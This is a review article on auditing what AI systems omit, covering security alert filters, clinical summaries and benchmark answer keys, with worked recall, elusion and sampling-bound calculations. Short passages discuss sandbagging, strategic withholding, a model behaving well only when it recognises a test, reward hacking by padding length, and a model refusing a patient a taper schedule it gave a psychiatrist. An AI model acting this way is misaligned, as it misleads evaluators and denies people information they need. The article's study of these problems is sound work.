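# Auditing what AI systems leave out, filter, or decline to surface

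## What an omission is and why it is hard to see

People increasingly act on information that AI systems have selected for them. Language models sort security alerts and close those that look harmless, summarize patients' records for physicians, and answer test questions that developers and governments use to judge what a model can do. Each system shows people part of what it has and leaves out the rest. An omission audit examines what the system left out to determine how much of it people needed and, where the evidence allows, why the system did not show it.

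A system can fail by omission even when everything it shows is correct. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 35 intrusion alerts, five from real attacks and 30 false alarms. GPT-5 correctly classed all 30 false alarms and four of the five attacks, an accuracy of 97.1%. An analyst who received only the alerts classed as real would have checked those four and found no mistake, because the fifth attack was among the 31 alerts classed as harmless.

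AI-written summaries have the same weakness. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl and colleagues (2026) collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians on summaries produced by health record software. Most of the feedback was favourable, but the physicians reported missing information more often than hallucinations, or statements the record does not support. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts as 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations. One hallucination changed a patient's "moderate" narrowing of a heart valve to "severe". A physician who doubts that word can check the chart, but if the summary never mentions the valve, nothing in it prompts the physician to check. The ratio varies between settings. Williams and colleagues (2025), cited in *OmitEHR*, found omissions in 47% of GPT-4's emergency department summaries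 and hallucinations in 42%.

An omitted fact is hard to detect because it "leaves no output span to inspect" (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026, *COVERAGE-TRACE*). To test a claim for fabrication, a reviewer takes the claim and looks for support in the source. To find an omission, the reviewer has to start from the source, decide which of its facts matter, and check whether the summary covers them, so the work grows with the length of the source rather than the summary. Some automated graders do not attempt this. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reproduces a grading prompt from a working clinical product in which the developers instructed the grader not to flag omissions.

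### Omission, fabrication and misleading emphasis

An omission occurs when a system fails to surface something true and relevant that the task called for and that the system had or could have had. Omission differs from fabrication, in which the system produces false content, and from misleading emphasis, in which every statement is true but the framing or selection leads the reader to a false conclusion. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy of deception in language models on the same division and calls misleading emphasis "pragmatic distortion".

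*Dont ignore omissions!*, Reiter's essay on evaluating computer-generated text, has a case that shows the difference: a patient tells a doctor that he feels hot all the time. A summary that reports a temperature of 39 degrees, when nobody took one, contains a fabrication. A summary that leaves out the complaint contains an omission. A third summary might mention the complaint last, in a list of minor remarks below a paragraph on how well the patient is doing. It contains no false sentence, but a hurried reader will still miss the complaint. The line between the last two summaries is not sharp, because summaries often create emphasis by leaving things out.

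Four kinds of omission recur in the research, and they call for different audits.

Filtered alerts are whole items that a system drops. The items it shows form the surfaced set, and the items it received but did not show form the excluded pool. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of organising an alert-investigating agent around GPT-4.1, and each dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. The problem persists in models newer than GPT-4.1. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested triage by language models, including Gemini 4, in a simulated corporate network. A model deciding on its own removed 90% of the false positives it saw, but also 31–44% of the attacks.

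A dropped caveat is a smaller omission, in which the text keeps a claim but loses the qualification, quantity or condition that limited it. For example, a summary may include "the treatment worked", which is faithful to one sentence of a trial report, but omit the next sentence, which restricts the result to adults. Karkehabadi and colleagues point out that such a summary can pass a test of factual support, since the source supports what the summary includes.

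Strategic silence occurs when a system has information but leaves it out because of the effect of doing so. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) came close to showing this with paired medical questions, one in a patient's words and one in a physician's. In one pair, someone who takes the sedative alprazolam has ten days of pills left and no prescriber, and stopping suddenly can cause seizures. Anthropic's Claude Opus refused to give the patient a schedule for reducing the dose in all five graded responses but gave the psychiatrist one in all five, so the model had the information. Its refusals did warn against stopping abruptly and suggested ways to get an emergency prescription, and ten days is too short for a safe full taper. The case shows that disclosure depended on how the question was framed, but not why, or whether the silence was wrong.

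Sandbagging means performing below one's true capability on an evaluation. Shi and colleagues classify it as fabrication, a false claim about what the model can do. For the evaluator, though, it works as an omission, because the test results lack evidence of an ability and make the model look weaker than it is.

### The two-by-two table

Each decision a filter makes falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the item was relevant and whether the system surfaced it. The numbers below describe one of the agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested, which investigated each alert three times and took the majority verdict. Of the 1,247 alerts in the test set, 225 came from attacks. The agent caught 45.8% of the attack alerts and sent 8.5% of all alerts to analysts. All four cells can be calculated from these figures.

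| | Surfaced | Not surfaced | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant (attack) | 103 | 122 | 225 |
| Not relevant (benign) | 3 | 1,019 | 1,022 |
| Total | 106 | 1,141 | 1,247 |

Four rates follow from it:

- Recall is the share of all relevant items that the system surfaced: 103 / 225 = 45.8%. The miss rate is one minus recall, here 54.2%.
- Precision is the share of surfaced items that are relevant: 103 / 106 = 97.2%.
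- The false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant items that the system surfaced: 3 / 1,022 = 0.3%.
- Elusion, or the false omission rate, is the share of the excluded pool that is relevant: 122 / 1,141 = 10.7%.

An analyst who works from the agent's output sees only the "Surfaced" column. Of the four rates, only precision can be computed from that column alone, and at 97.2% it looks excellent. The other three require information about alerts the analyst never received. Overall accuracy is no substitute for them, because an agent that dismissed every alert would have missed every attack and still been right on 82% of alerts, compared with 90% for this agent.

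Elusion and the miss rate are easy to confuse, and the confusion flatters the filter. They share a numerator, the 122 missed attacks, but elusion divides it by everything the system hid and the miss rate divides it by everything relevant. Write p for the share of incoming items that are relevant, R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate. Then

elusion = p(1 − R) / [p(1 − R) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

and elusion shrinks as relevant items become rarer, even if the filter gets no better. Suppose the same agent, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, faced the same 225 attacks among a hundred times as many benign alerts. Elusion would fall from 10.7% to about 0.12%. A vendor could then report that 99.9% of dismissed alerts were harmless, and the agent would still be missing 54.2% of the attacks. Precision would also drop, to about 26%, with no change in how the agent treats any given alert.

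Misses on this scale are avoidable. On the same alerts and with the same underlying model, Tsegai and colleagues built a second system, AIDA, that requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate it. It surfaced 218 of the 225 attacks at a precision of 94.8% and sent analysts 18.4% of the alerts instead of 8.5%.

The table also works for written text, with facts in place of alerts, but it is harder to fill in because someone first has to decide which facts in the source count as relevant.

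### Side effects and selected omissions

Omissions that look the same can have different causes. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user there is strong clinical evidence that a supplement treats anxiety. The model may lack accurate information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have the negative evidence but leave it out because training rewarded agreement with users. Or it may have an objective that the user's false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged.

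Shi and colleagues call misleading output "behavioral" when it is a side effect of training and "strategic" when a system selects it because it advances an objective. To call an output strategic, they require functional evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the output on that basis. Deliberate withholding is the strategic form of omission, and the term does not imply that the system is conscious. The two categories are ends of a continuum, and an output's place on it depends on the best-supported explanation for that output, which can seldom be determined from the output alone.

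If omissions are a side effect of training, developers can reduce them by changing what training rewards. That may not be enough if the system selects what to omit. Such a system might also behave well whenever it recognises a test, and a clean audit result would then be weak evidence of how it behaves in use.

Some omissions originate outside the model. *The Reasons AI May Act Secretive*, in Communications of the ACM, quotes Peter Swimm, a former principal program manager at Microsoft Copilot Studio, who notes that consumer products place a layer of rules between the user and the model. When an answer about security flaws is incomplete, that layer may have removed the missing part, in which case retraining the model would not restore it.

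### How common omissions are, and how seldom researchers test for them

Medicine has some of the best measurements of how much omissions matter. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) adapted 100 cases from questions that primary care physicians had sent to specialists at Stanford, and added 1,000 variants that changed details without changing the right advice. For every case, three board-certified physicians rated a long list of possible actions from 1 to 9. A system made an error of omission if it failed to recommend an action that scored 7 or more, and an error of commission if it recommended one that scored 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated the potential harm as severe.

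Wu and colleagues' latest figures cover 20 language models and four clinical tools that search the medical literature. Following the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. (Reiter's essay gives 76%, from an earlier version of the study.) Nearly all the models had lower recall than precision. Wu and colleagues add that a trusted but incomplete answer "looks identical to one that is comprehensive".

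The method probably accounts for some of the 80%. The automated grader was strict and often scored an action as omitted when the answer only implied it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a model may not treat as part of the question. The unanimity rule limits how far this can inflate the severe category, and the grader agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another. The study also does not show that physicians would do better without the tools. A reference plan of doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any system tested.

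Few deception benchmarks test for omission. Shi and colleagues coded 50 benchmarks relevant to deception and report that all of them test fabrication, 18% test omission and three touch on misleading emphasis. (Their listing codes one, AbstentionBench, as omission only, so the count for fabrication should probably be 49.) Only 16% concern deception aimed at evaluators, the audience that sandbagging would target. They attribute the shortage of omission tests to the difficulty of specifying what the system should have said.

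Reiter found a similar imbalance in the research literature. A search of the papers from the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics returned 96 that mentioned "hallucination" and none that mentioned "omission". For EMNLP, another large conference in the field, the counts were 64 and 1. A keyword search misses work that uses terms such as "completeness" or "coverage", but that is unlikely to fully explain a gap this large.

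### Omission is relative to a task

Every audit of omissions is limited by the fact that filters and summaries are meant to leave things out. A filter that surfaced every alert would have perfect recall but would be useless. Reiter points out that unimportant data can make a text summary worse, so the test is whether the summary contains the content its purpose requires.

A good medical summary may leave out much of the record. Lin and colleagues compared 2.9 million sentences from the notes of 5,000 hospital admissions with clinicians' summaries of those stays. A language model labeled 63.5% of the sentences as having no counterpart in the summary and only 5.9% as appearing there directly. The model agreed only moderately with clinicians, so these percentages are rough. Even so, an auditor who counted every missing sentence as a fault would find fault with nearly any summary a competent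 physician writes.

Anyone who claims that a system omitted something therefore has to name the task as well as the missing item. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* does this for clinical notes by counting only findings, medications, warnings and similar items that are "material to the patient's care". The same note can pass for one purpose and fail for another. A reader commenting on Reiter's essay points out that many health systems treat a service as not performed if nobody documented it, so a detail that matters little to the next physician may decide whether the hospital gets paid. Some omissions are also correct. A customer-service model that declines to read out a stored card number is withholding true information it has, but auditors should not count that as a miss.

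## Deciding what the system should have surfaced

What counts as an omission depends on the task, so an audit begins with an answer key, a list of what the system should have surfaced. For a filter, the key labels each incoming item as relevant or irrelevant. For a summary, it lists the facts the summary has to contain. Errors in the key cause errors in the results. If a relevant item is missing from the key, the auditor cannot count the system's failure to surface it. If the key includes facts nobody needed, a good summary will appear to have omissions.

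Auditors build keys in four main ways. They ask experts what the output should contain, extract facts from the source, pool what several systems found, or require whatever most comparable models mention.

### Lists from experts

Experts can identify specific omissions that other readers notice only vaguely. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), scientists judged a language model's answers to questions about their own papers. One question asked how engineers had tested an array of microphones before putting it into service. The answer gave the place, the year and the number of microphones that failed. The expert called it accurate but incomplete because it omitted the main test, the source of most of what the engineers learned about improving the array. That comment is specific enough to add to an answer key, unlike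 the comment from a model developer, who noted only that the same answer lacked detail and crucial information.

One expert's list is a poor answer key, however, because competent people choose different facts. At the 2003 Document Understanding Conference, which evaluated summarization systems, judges scored each summary against one human-written summary. Some human summaries scored as low as 0.1, and some machine summaries scored as high as 0.5. In response, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004) proposed the Pyramid method, which builds the key from several people's summaries of the same documents.

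Annotators split the summaries into content units, each no longer than a clause, and match the units that mean the same thing. A unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. In an example about the Lockerbie bombing, all four writers reported that two Libyans had been officially accused, so that unit has a weight of 4. Three writers dated the indictment to 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. The score of a new summary is

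P = D / Max

where D is the total weight of its units and Max is the highest total that any summary with the same number of units could reach. Suppose two units have a weight of 4 and four have a weight of 3. The best four-unit summary includes both of the heaviest units and any two of the others, for a total of 14. Six different summaries reach that total, so the method does not penalise a writer for a reasonable choice among equals. A summary with one unit of weight 4, two of weight 3 and one of weight 1 scores 11/14, or 0.79.

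This formula is flawed for an omission audit because Max depends on the size of the summary under test. A summary that consists of one weight-4 unit scores 4/4 even though it leaves out everything else. This did little harm at the conference, where summaries were about 100 words long. *Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (2019) describes the Pyramid score as essentially "recall-style", but when lengths vary, the score measures recall only if the auditor divides by the weight of all the required content.

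Nenkova and Passonneau also tested how many writers a key needs. With one summary as the key, the chance of misjudging how two other summaries compared was 35%. With five it was 10%, and most of the remaining errors missed a difference between the summaries rather than reversing their order. They recommend four or five writers, which is enough to rank summaries, but adding more writers still lengthened the list. Four summaries yielded 34 to 40 distinct units, and ten yielded about 60. One summary of a crisis at Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against a key from three writers and 0.52 against a key from nine. The larger key gave more weight to four facts the summary had left out, including the airline's failed talks with Cathay Pacific.

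The main drawback is labour, though *QAPyramid* (2024) points out that annotators can reuse the units for every system they test on the same documents. It also notes that the definition of a unit remains ambiguous. An annotator who splits a prescription into drug, dose and frequency can record three omissions where another records one.

### Facts extracted from the source

The auditor can also build the key from the material the system received, which avoids relying on what earlier writers chose to include. This matters in medicine, where *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* built its key from transcripts because clinicians' reference notes were incomplete.

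Language models have made it easy to extract the facts that a good answer should contain. *The Great Nugget Recall* (2025) describes the AutoNuggetizer, a tool that gives a model a question and a set of documents and has it list these facts as short "nuggets". The model labels each nugget "vital" or "okay" and then checks which ones an answer supports. Organisers used the tool at the 2024 Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running evaluation of search systems, where dozens of teams took part.

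The most common fault of such keys is including too much. Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, used the tool with GPT-4o to grade one-paragraph answers to 6,733 questions. For open-ended questions, such as requests for biographies, the key held 24 nuggets on average, and ordinary answers covered 24% of them. Even among questions with one correct answer, 54% of ordinary answers lacked at least one nugget that the model had labeled vital. Some of those answers were no doubt wrong, but when more than half of ordinary answers to factual questions fall short of the key, it probably includes things that a paragraph does not need. Wanner and colleagues add that the nuggets depend on which documents the extractor receives, and that nobody has established whether a birthplace matters more than an occupation in a biography.

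### Pooling what several systems find

When a filter handles thousands of items, checking them all may be impractical. Auditors can instead run several systems, check every item that at least one of them surfaced, and use the relevant ones as the answer key. Any item in the key that a system didn't surface counts as a miss for that system.

*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) compares four workflows for screening 1,131 records of studies on how people interpret one another's gaze: the review lead working alone, a team of four assistants, Gemini 3, and ChatGPT 5.4. The researchers sought the full text of every record that at least one workflow kept. They obtained 859 of the 922 texts they sought and found 316 eligible for the review.

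Pooling improved this key. The review lead had kept 262 of the 316 and the team 260, but together they had kept 310. A key based on the lead's choices alone would have lacked 54 eligible studies. Including people also mattered, because seven eligible studies were each kept by only one of these four workflows and five further language-model runs, and that one was always the review lead or the team.

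The weakness is that nobody read in full the 209 records that all four workflows discarded, so none of them could count as a miss. A later ChatGPT 5.4 run, which worked through the records ten at a time, kept 13 of the 209. The researchers reread those titles and abstracts and judged that 11 were clearly out of scope and that the other two would have warranted a full reading. By then they had fixed the set of texts to retrieve, so the two studies' eligibility remains unknown and keeping them did not count in the later run's favour. Figalová and colleagues therefore call their measure "operational recall", meaning recall of the eligible studies that this process was able to find.

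Two studies would hardly change the results. If 5% of the 209 were eligible, the review lead's recall would fall only from 82.9% to about 80%. The larger uncertainty comes from the 4,160 records that the review lead removed by title alone before the comparison began. The study did not check those exclusions. The title screen was meant to be cautious, but if just 1% of those records were eligible, the lead's recall over the whole search would be about 73%. A pooled key leaves out any eligible records that never reached the pool. It also favours the systems that built it, because a system added later can lose credit for a correct find that all the others missed.

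### Agreement among peer models

Some questions have no source document to extract from and no obvious panel of experts. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, a study of what models leave out about political figures, and used agreement among the models to decide what an answer should include. They call a refusal "hard censorship" and an answer that leaves out an expected element "soft censorship". Despite the name, soft censorship measures omission and does not require intent, which they say they often could not assess.

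The study covered 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 2,371 political figures. Each prompt was "Tell me about" followed by a name, in as many of the six official UN languages as the model supported. This produced 156,486 responses, 3.3% of them refusals. Gemini 2.0 Flash then compared the descriptions with three lists: the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and crimes under international conventions. For each entry, it recorded whether the response described the person as advancing the norm, harming it, both or neither.

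If at least 80% of the models that gave a valid description of a person included the same accusation or the same praise, that element went on the answer key for that person. Any other model that described the person without mentioning it was counted as omitting it. For example, the answer key had at least one criminal accusation for 310 figures born in developed countries other than the United States. GPT-4o left out at least one of those accusations for 9% of them, about 28 people.

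The method is inexpensive, works in many languages and does not require anyone to decide in advance what a fair account of a politician contains. It can reveal a model that differs from its peers, but not an omission that they all share. The 80% rule also hides omissions shared by only a few models. With 14 valid answers, 12 must mention an element before it enters the key, so the method can never find more than two models omitting the same thing. If a third model leaves it out, only 78.6% mention it, and the method records no omission for any of them. The panel included three models from Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Qwen and Wenxiaoyan. If all three left out an accusation that the other 11 reported, the results would not show the omission.

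The data cannot show how often this happened. When the models answered in English about crimes, they reached a consensus for only 9 of the 57 figures born in China, compared with 102 of the 408 born elsewhere in Asia. Shared silence could produce that gap, but so could real disagreement or a difference in who the figures were. With only nine people in the denominator, one omission changes a model's rate by 11 percentage points. Noels and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ahmed and Knockel, which found that Western models also avoid topics banned in China when the prompt is in Simplified Chinese, though not in Traditional Chinese. If censored training text affects the whole panel, the consensus will reflect that censorship.

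A second problem is that Noels and colleagues did not control for response length. They report that Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Claude, which had high omission rates, also gave shorter answers on average. A short answer may leave out a war crime because it leaves out most details. Auditors could distinguish brevity from selective omission by fixing the length, or by checking whether the model drops neutral facts, such as the offices a person held, as often as it drops accusations.

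Refusals complicate the comparison further, because omissions can be counted only when a model answers. YandexGPT often refused questions about Russian figures, so its omission rate for them covers only the figures it described. The panel was also mostly Western, and Noels and colleagues warn that this may overstate omissions by the other models. Peer agreement depends too much on the choice of peers to serve as the only answer key, so it is best used to find answers worth checking against an independent list of facts.

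### Grading omissions by severity

The entries in a key differ in importance, whichever method produces it. Suppose a key for a medical summary has two critical facts (a drug allergy and a changed dose) and 18 minor ones. A short summary includes both critical facts and four minor ones, so its recall is 6/20, or 30%. A long summary includes 12 minor facts and neither critical one, so its recall is 60%. An audit that counts all omissions equally scores the long summary twice as high, even though it is the dangerous one.

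Weights can correct this, but the choice of weights may decide the outcome. If each critical fact counts w times as much as a minor one, the short summary scores 2w + 4 points and the long one scores 12, so the short summary ranks higher only if w is greater than 4.

Wanner and colleagues tested the effect of weighting by having GPT-4o delete the most important information from each answer. When the question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to, the altered answer still described his military resistance and fame but no longer mentioned the Apache. For questions with a single answer, these deletions lowered equal-weight recall from 27.7% to 19.1% and recall of vital facts from 52.4% to 27.5%. A standard measure of factual precision did not fall. The deletions also removed about a quarter of the claims in the average answer, so the drop in equal-weight recall probably overstates how well that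 measure detects the loss of one key fact. Counting only vital facts helped less for open-ended questions, where it is less clear which facts are vital.

Wanner and colleagues do not say where the weights should come from. In medicine, they can reflect potential harm, which Wu and colleagues had physicians rate in the study of medical advice. Graders also need written definitions of importance. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, two models that graded importance without a rubric agreed little more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.18, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two with a rubric reached 0.66, though on a different set of items. Reasonable people will choose different weights, so reporting separate counts of the critical and minor items the system missed is safer than publishing a single combined score.

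### Why equal counting rewards long output

Adding a sentence to an answer can raise its recall but cannot lower it, so judging a system only on omissions rewards including everything. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), researchers asked two models for concise, default or detailed responses to the same clinical scenarios. From concise to detailed, the median length rose from about 500 to 1,900 characters for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from about 800 to 2,500 for Qwen3.8-Max, and both models' scores rose with length.

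Longer answers may have a greater advantage in coverage when the answer key is generated automatically. *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* (2026), a participant's account of the latest TREC evaluation of AI-written answers, reports a correlation between length and coverage of 0.42 in the first batch of topics and 0.72 in the second, where the key consisted of automatically generated nuggets. The longer answers came from different systems than the shorter ones, so length alone may not explain their higher coverage.

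The incentive matters in practice when developers train a model on such scores. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), responses grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer responses met more of the criteria that required something to be present, but length had essentially no relationship with whether they met the criteria that required something to be absent.

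However, length alone does not earn points. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared answers of about 230 characters from one model with answers of about 520 characters from another, and their average scores were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868). Within any one question, longer answers tended to score higher because they covered more of the rubric. The grading is therefore biased towards breadth, even when the reader has no use for the extra material.

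One remedy is to penalize length. HealthBench Professional, a benchmark of medical answers, deducts 2.94 points for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), Claude Opus 5 leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 67.9 to 62.4 without this adjustment, but GPT-5.6 Sol leads by 59.1 to 57.8 with it. These figures imply that the two models would tie at a penalty of about 2.4 points per 1,000 characters, so a fairly small change in the penalty can reverse the ranking.

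Auditors can avoid that choice by reporting a second measure alongside recall. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) describes an evaluation framework that pairs nugget recall with sentence precision. *Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports nugget density, the number of required facts covered per sentence. A report that covers 12 facts in 40 sentences has a density of 0.3, and one that covers 10 facts in 12 sentences has a density of 0.83. Readers can decide whether two more facts justify 28 more sentences.

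### How the review standard changes the count

Even with a good key, someone has to decide whether a gap counts as an error. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, measured how much depends on that decision. They audited three commercial AI scribes, which draft clinical notes from conversations between clinicians and patients. The scribes produced 565 notes from the same 142 consultations. The consultations were recorded, simulated or scripted, and none involved real patients.

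Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times, 11 times for specific kinds of error and once for any other error, and proposed 13,678 candidate errors. It rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the note and the full transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate if there was a defensible case for doing so. GPT-5.4 settled their disagreements. 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Excluding invented patient identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

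Fox and colleagues then took a fifth of the notes, with 1,295 candidates, and compared four review standards:

| Review standard | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error | Omissions as a share of upheld errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.5, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 settling disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% | 23.9% |
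| Claude Opus 5, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% | 28.2% |

Under the lenient instruction, the model was to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record. The share of notes counted as faulty rose from about a quarter to nearly all, even though the notes and candidates were the same.

The standard also affects which kinds of error the panel upholds. Omissions made up 23.1% of the 618 findings in the full census. In earlier audits of AI-written notes, their share was 54% and 83% (two products in one study by Biro and colleagues), 76% (Anderson and colleagues) and 86% (Kernberg and colleagues). Whether a note should have contained a fact is a matter of judgement, and under the strict instruction any defensible excuse was enough to reject a proposed omission. The panel upheld 24.6% of the candidates from the search for fabrications but only 6.1%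 of those from the search for omissions. It also accepted a fact as present if the note mentioned it anywhere, which was the reason for 10 of the rejections in a sample of 40 rejected omissions. Some other audit schemes would count such a fact as missing from the section where it belonged.

Fox and colleagues attribute their low figure to their counting method, not to unusually complete notes. Their experiment supports only part of that explanation. None of the four standards raised the share of omissions above 34%. If the panel had upheld proposed omissions as often as proposed fabrications, the share in the full census would have been about 44%, still below every earlier figure. The remaining difference may come from how omissions were found, since people who read a note for missing content may propose more of them than the model did. It may also come from the products, as the two that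 Biro and colleagues tested differed by 29 percentage points under the same reviewers.

These differences have practical consequences. NHS England's guidance requires organisations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, and a supplier could change that rate several-fold by changing the instructions to its reviewers. To make an omission rate interpretable, an auditor has to disclose:

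- Where the answer key came from, and the rubric for grading severity.
- The exact instruction to the reviewers, and which people or models applied it.
- Whether a fact counts as present if it appears in the wrong section.
- What the search covered and what a filter removed before review. In the census, Claude Opus 5 discarded 7,780 candidates as unimportant, and nobody checked them.
- The unit of the count. Several searches could report the same error, so the 618 findings represent roughly 265 distinct errors. Counting notes instead brings the census close to one earlier study: 15.4% of its notes had an omission, against 18% in a pilot by Taylor and colleagues.
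- How people checked the results. Two clinicians, one of them an author, upheld 32 of the 33 findings they were shown. They also judged as genuine all 13 of the rejected candidates mixed in with them, which suggests that the panel was stricter than clinicians would be, or that clinicians tend to accept whatever an auditor puts in front of them.

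## Estimating what a filter missed by sampling what it hid

Auditors can label a random sample of the items a filter excluded and calculate how many relevant items the rest could contain. Labeling everything is impractical for most filters, because a team with time to do that would not need a filter. Much of the work on this method comes from e-discovery, the search for documents that a party to a lawsuit must hand over. The collections can run to millions of documents, and software discards most of them before anyone reads them, so the opposing side wants evidence that the discarded documents contain little of value.

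Suppose a security filter receives 50,000 alerts and surfaces 1,000. Analysts investigate all 1,000 and conclude that 400 come from real attacks. The filter's recall is 400 divided by the total number of alerts that come from real attacks. That total is unknown because nobody has looked at the other 49,000 alerts, the excluded pool.

### Why the surfaced alerts are not enough

The existing labels on the 1,000 surfaced alerts cannot, alone, guarantee anything about what the filter missed, as Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*.

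The proof compares a case where all 49,000 suppressed alerts are harmless with one where all 49,000 are real attacks. The surfaced alerts, their labels and the filter's decisions are identical in both cases, so a method that uses only this information behaves the same way in both. Suppose its upper limit on misses must hold at least 95% of the time, whatever the suppressed alerts turn out to be. When all of them are attacks, the method has to report 49,000 at least 95% of the time, so it must report 49,000 just as often when all of them are harmless. The only limit it can guarantee is the size of the whole pool, which the auditor already knew.

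The proof rules out guarantees, but not estimates that rest on assumptions. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) estimates recall from the scores that a document-ranking model assigns. If the model gives each unread document a probability of being relevant, the sum of those probabilities estimates how many relevant documents remain. This requires no extra labels, but it works only if the probabilities are accurate. For example, about one in a hundred documents scored at 1% should be relevant. If a filter gives a new kind of attack a score near zero, it will suppress the attack, and that score will add almost nothing to the estimate of what the filter missed.

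### Drawing the sample and calculating the limit

To get a guarantee without such assumptions, the auditor has to label some of the suppressed alerts:

1. Freeze the filter and write down the rule for the audit, including the sample size and the acceptable risk of error, before anyone sees a label.
2. Draw a random sample from the excluded pool.
3. Have people label the sample without knowing what the filter decided. One way is to mix the sampled alerts with surfaced ones and remove the filter's verdicts.
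4. Count the real attacks in the sample and calculate the largest number of misses consistent with that count.

If a share q of the pool is real, the chance that n random draws include no real alert is (1 − q)ⁿ. The auditor accepts a risk of error α, usually 5%, and looks for the largest q at which an empty sample would still occur with probability α. Solving (1 − q)ⁿ = α gives

q = 1 − α^(1/n)

If a sample of 600 suppressed alerts contains no real ones, q is 0.498%. Applied to 49,000 alerts, that allows up to 244 misses, so recall is at least 400/644, or 62%. If a sample of 3,000 contains no real ones, the limit falls to about 49 misses, and recall is at least 89%. At the 5% level, finding no real alerts in a sample of n rules out any share above about 3/n.

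If the sample does contain real alerts, the auditor looks for the largest q at which a sample with that many or fewer would still occur with probability α. The limits rise quickly:

| Alerts sampled | Real alerts found | Misses could number up to about | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 244 | 62% |
| 600 | 1 | 386 | 51% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 49 | 89% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 77 | 84% |
| 3,000 | 3 | 127 | 76% |

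These figures are limits, not best estimates. Finding one real alert in a sample of 600 suggests about 82 misses in the pool and a recall of 83%, but a sample that small could easily understate the misses by chance. The formula treats each draw as independent. An auditor who never draws the same alert twice can use the exact calculation for sampling without replacement, which slightly lowers the limits on misses for the two samples with no real alerts, to 242 and 47.

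The calculation also needs the 400, the number of relevant items the filter found, because a sample of the excluded pool only limits how many it missed. When nobody has checked the whole surfaced set, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari sample both the surfaced and the excluded items. In their worked example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences. An auditor labels 300 of the excluded sentences and finds none relevant, then labels 500 of the flagged ones and finds 100 relevant. From these samples, the auditor estimates that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences and found at least 4,983, so its recall is at least 85.3%. Each of the two limits has a 2.5% risk of error, so both hold together with 95% confidence.

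The result applies only to the 50,000 alerts the sample came from. It can help estimate what the filter will miss next month if the filter has not changed and the mix of alerts is similar, but attackers have reasons to change the mix.

### How many labels a guarantee takes

A sample of 3,000 is three times as many alerts as the filter surfaced, so it is natural to look for something cheaper. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that there is little to gain. Write N₀ for the size of the excluded pool, and suppose the auditor wants to rule out m or more misses. The audit may wrongly pass such a filter with probability at most δ, and must pass a filter that missed nothing with probability at least 1 − β. Any such audit must, when the pool is clean, label on average at least

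(1 − β − δ) × N₀/m

suppressed items. This holds even if the auditor chooses each item in light of the labels so far and also labels the entire surfaced set.

To see why, suppose m randomly chosen items in a clean pool are made relevant. An audit that labels T suppressed items finds at least one of them with probability at most mT/N₀. If it finds none, its labels are the same as they would have been in the clean pool, so it reaches the same verdict, which is usually to pass the filter. The risk of a wrong pass is therefore low only if T is large enough that the audit usually finds one of the m items.

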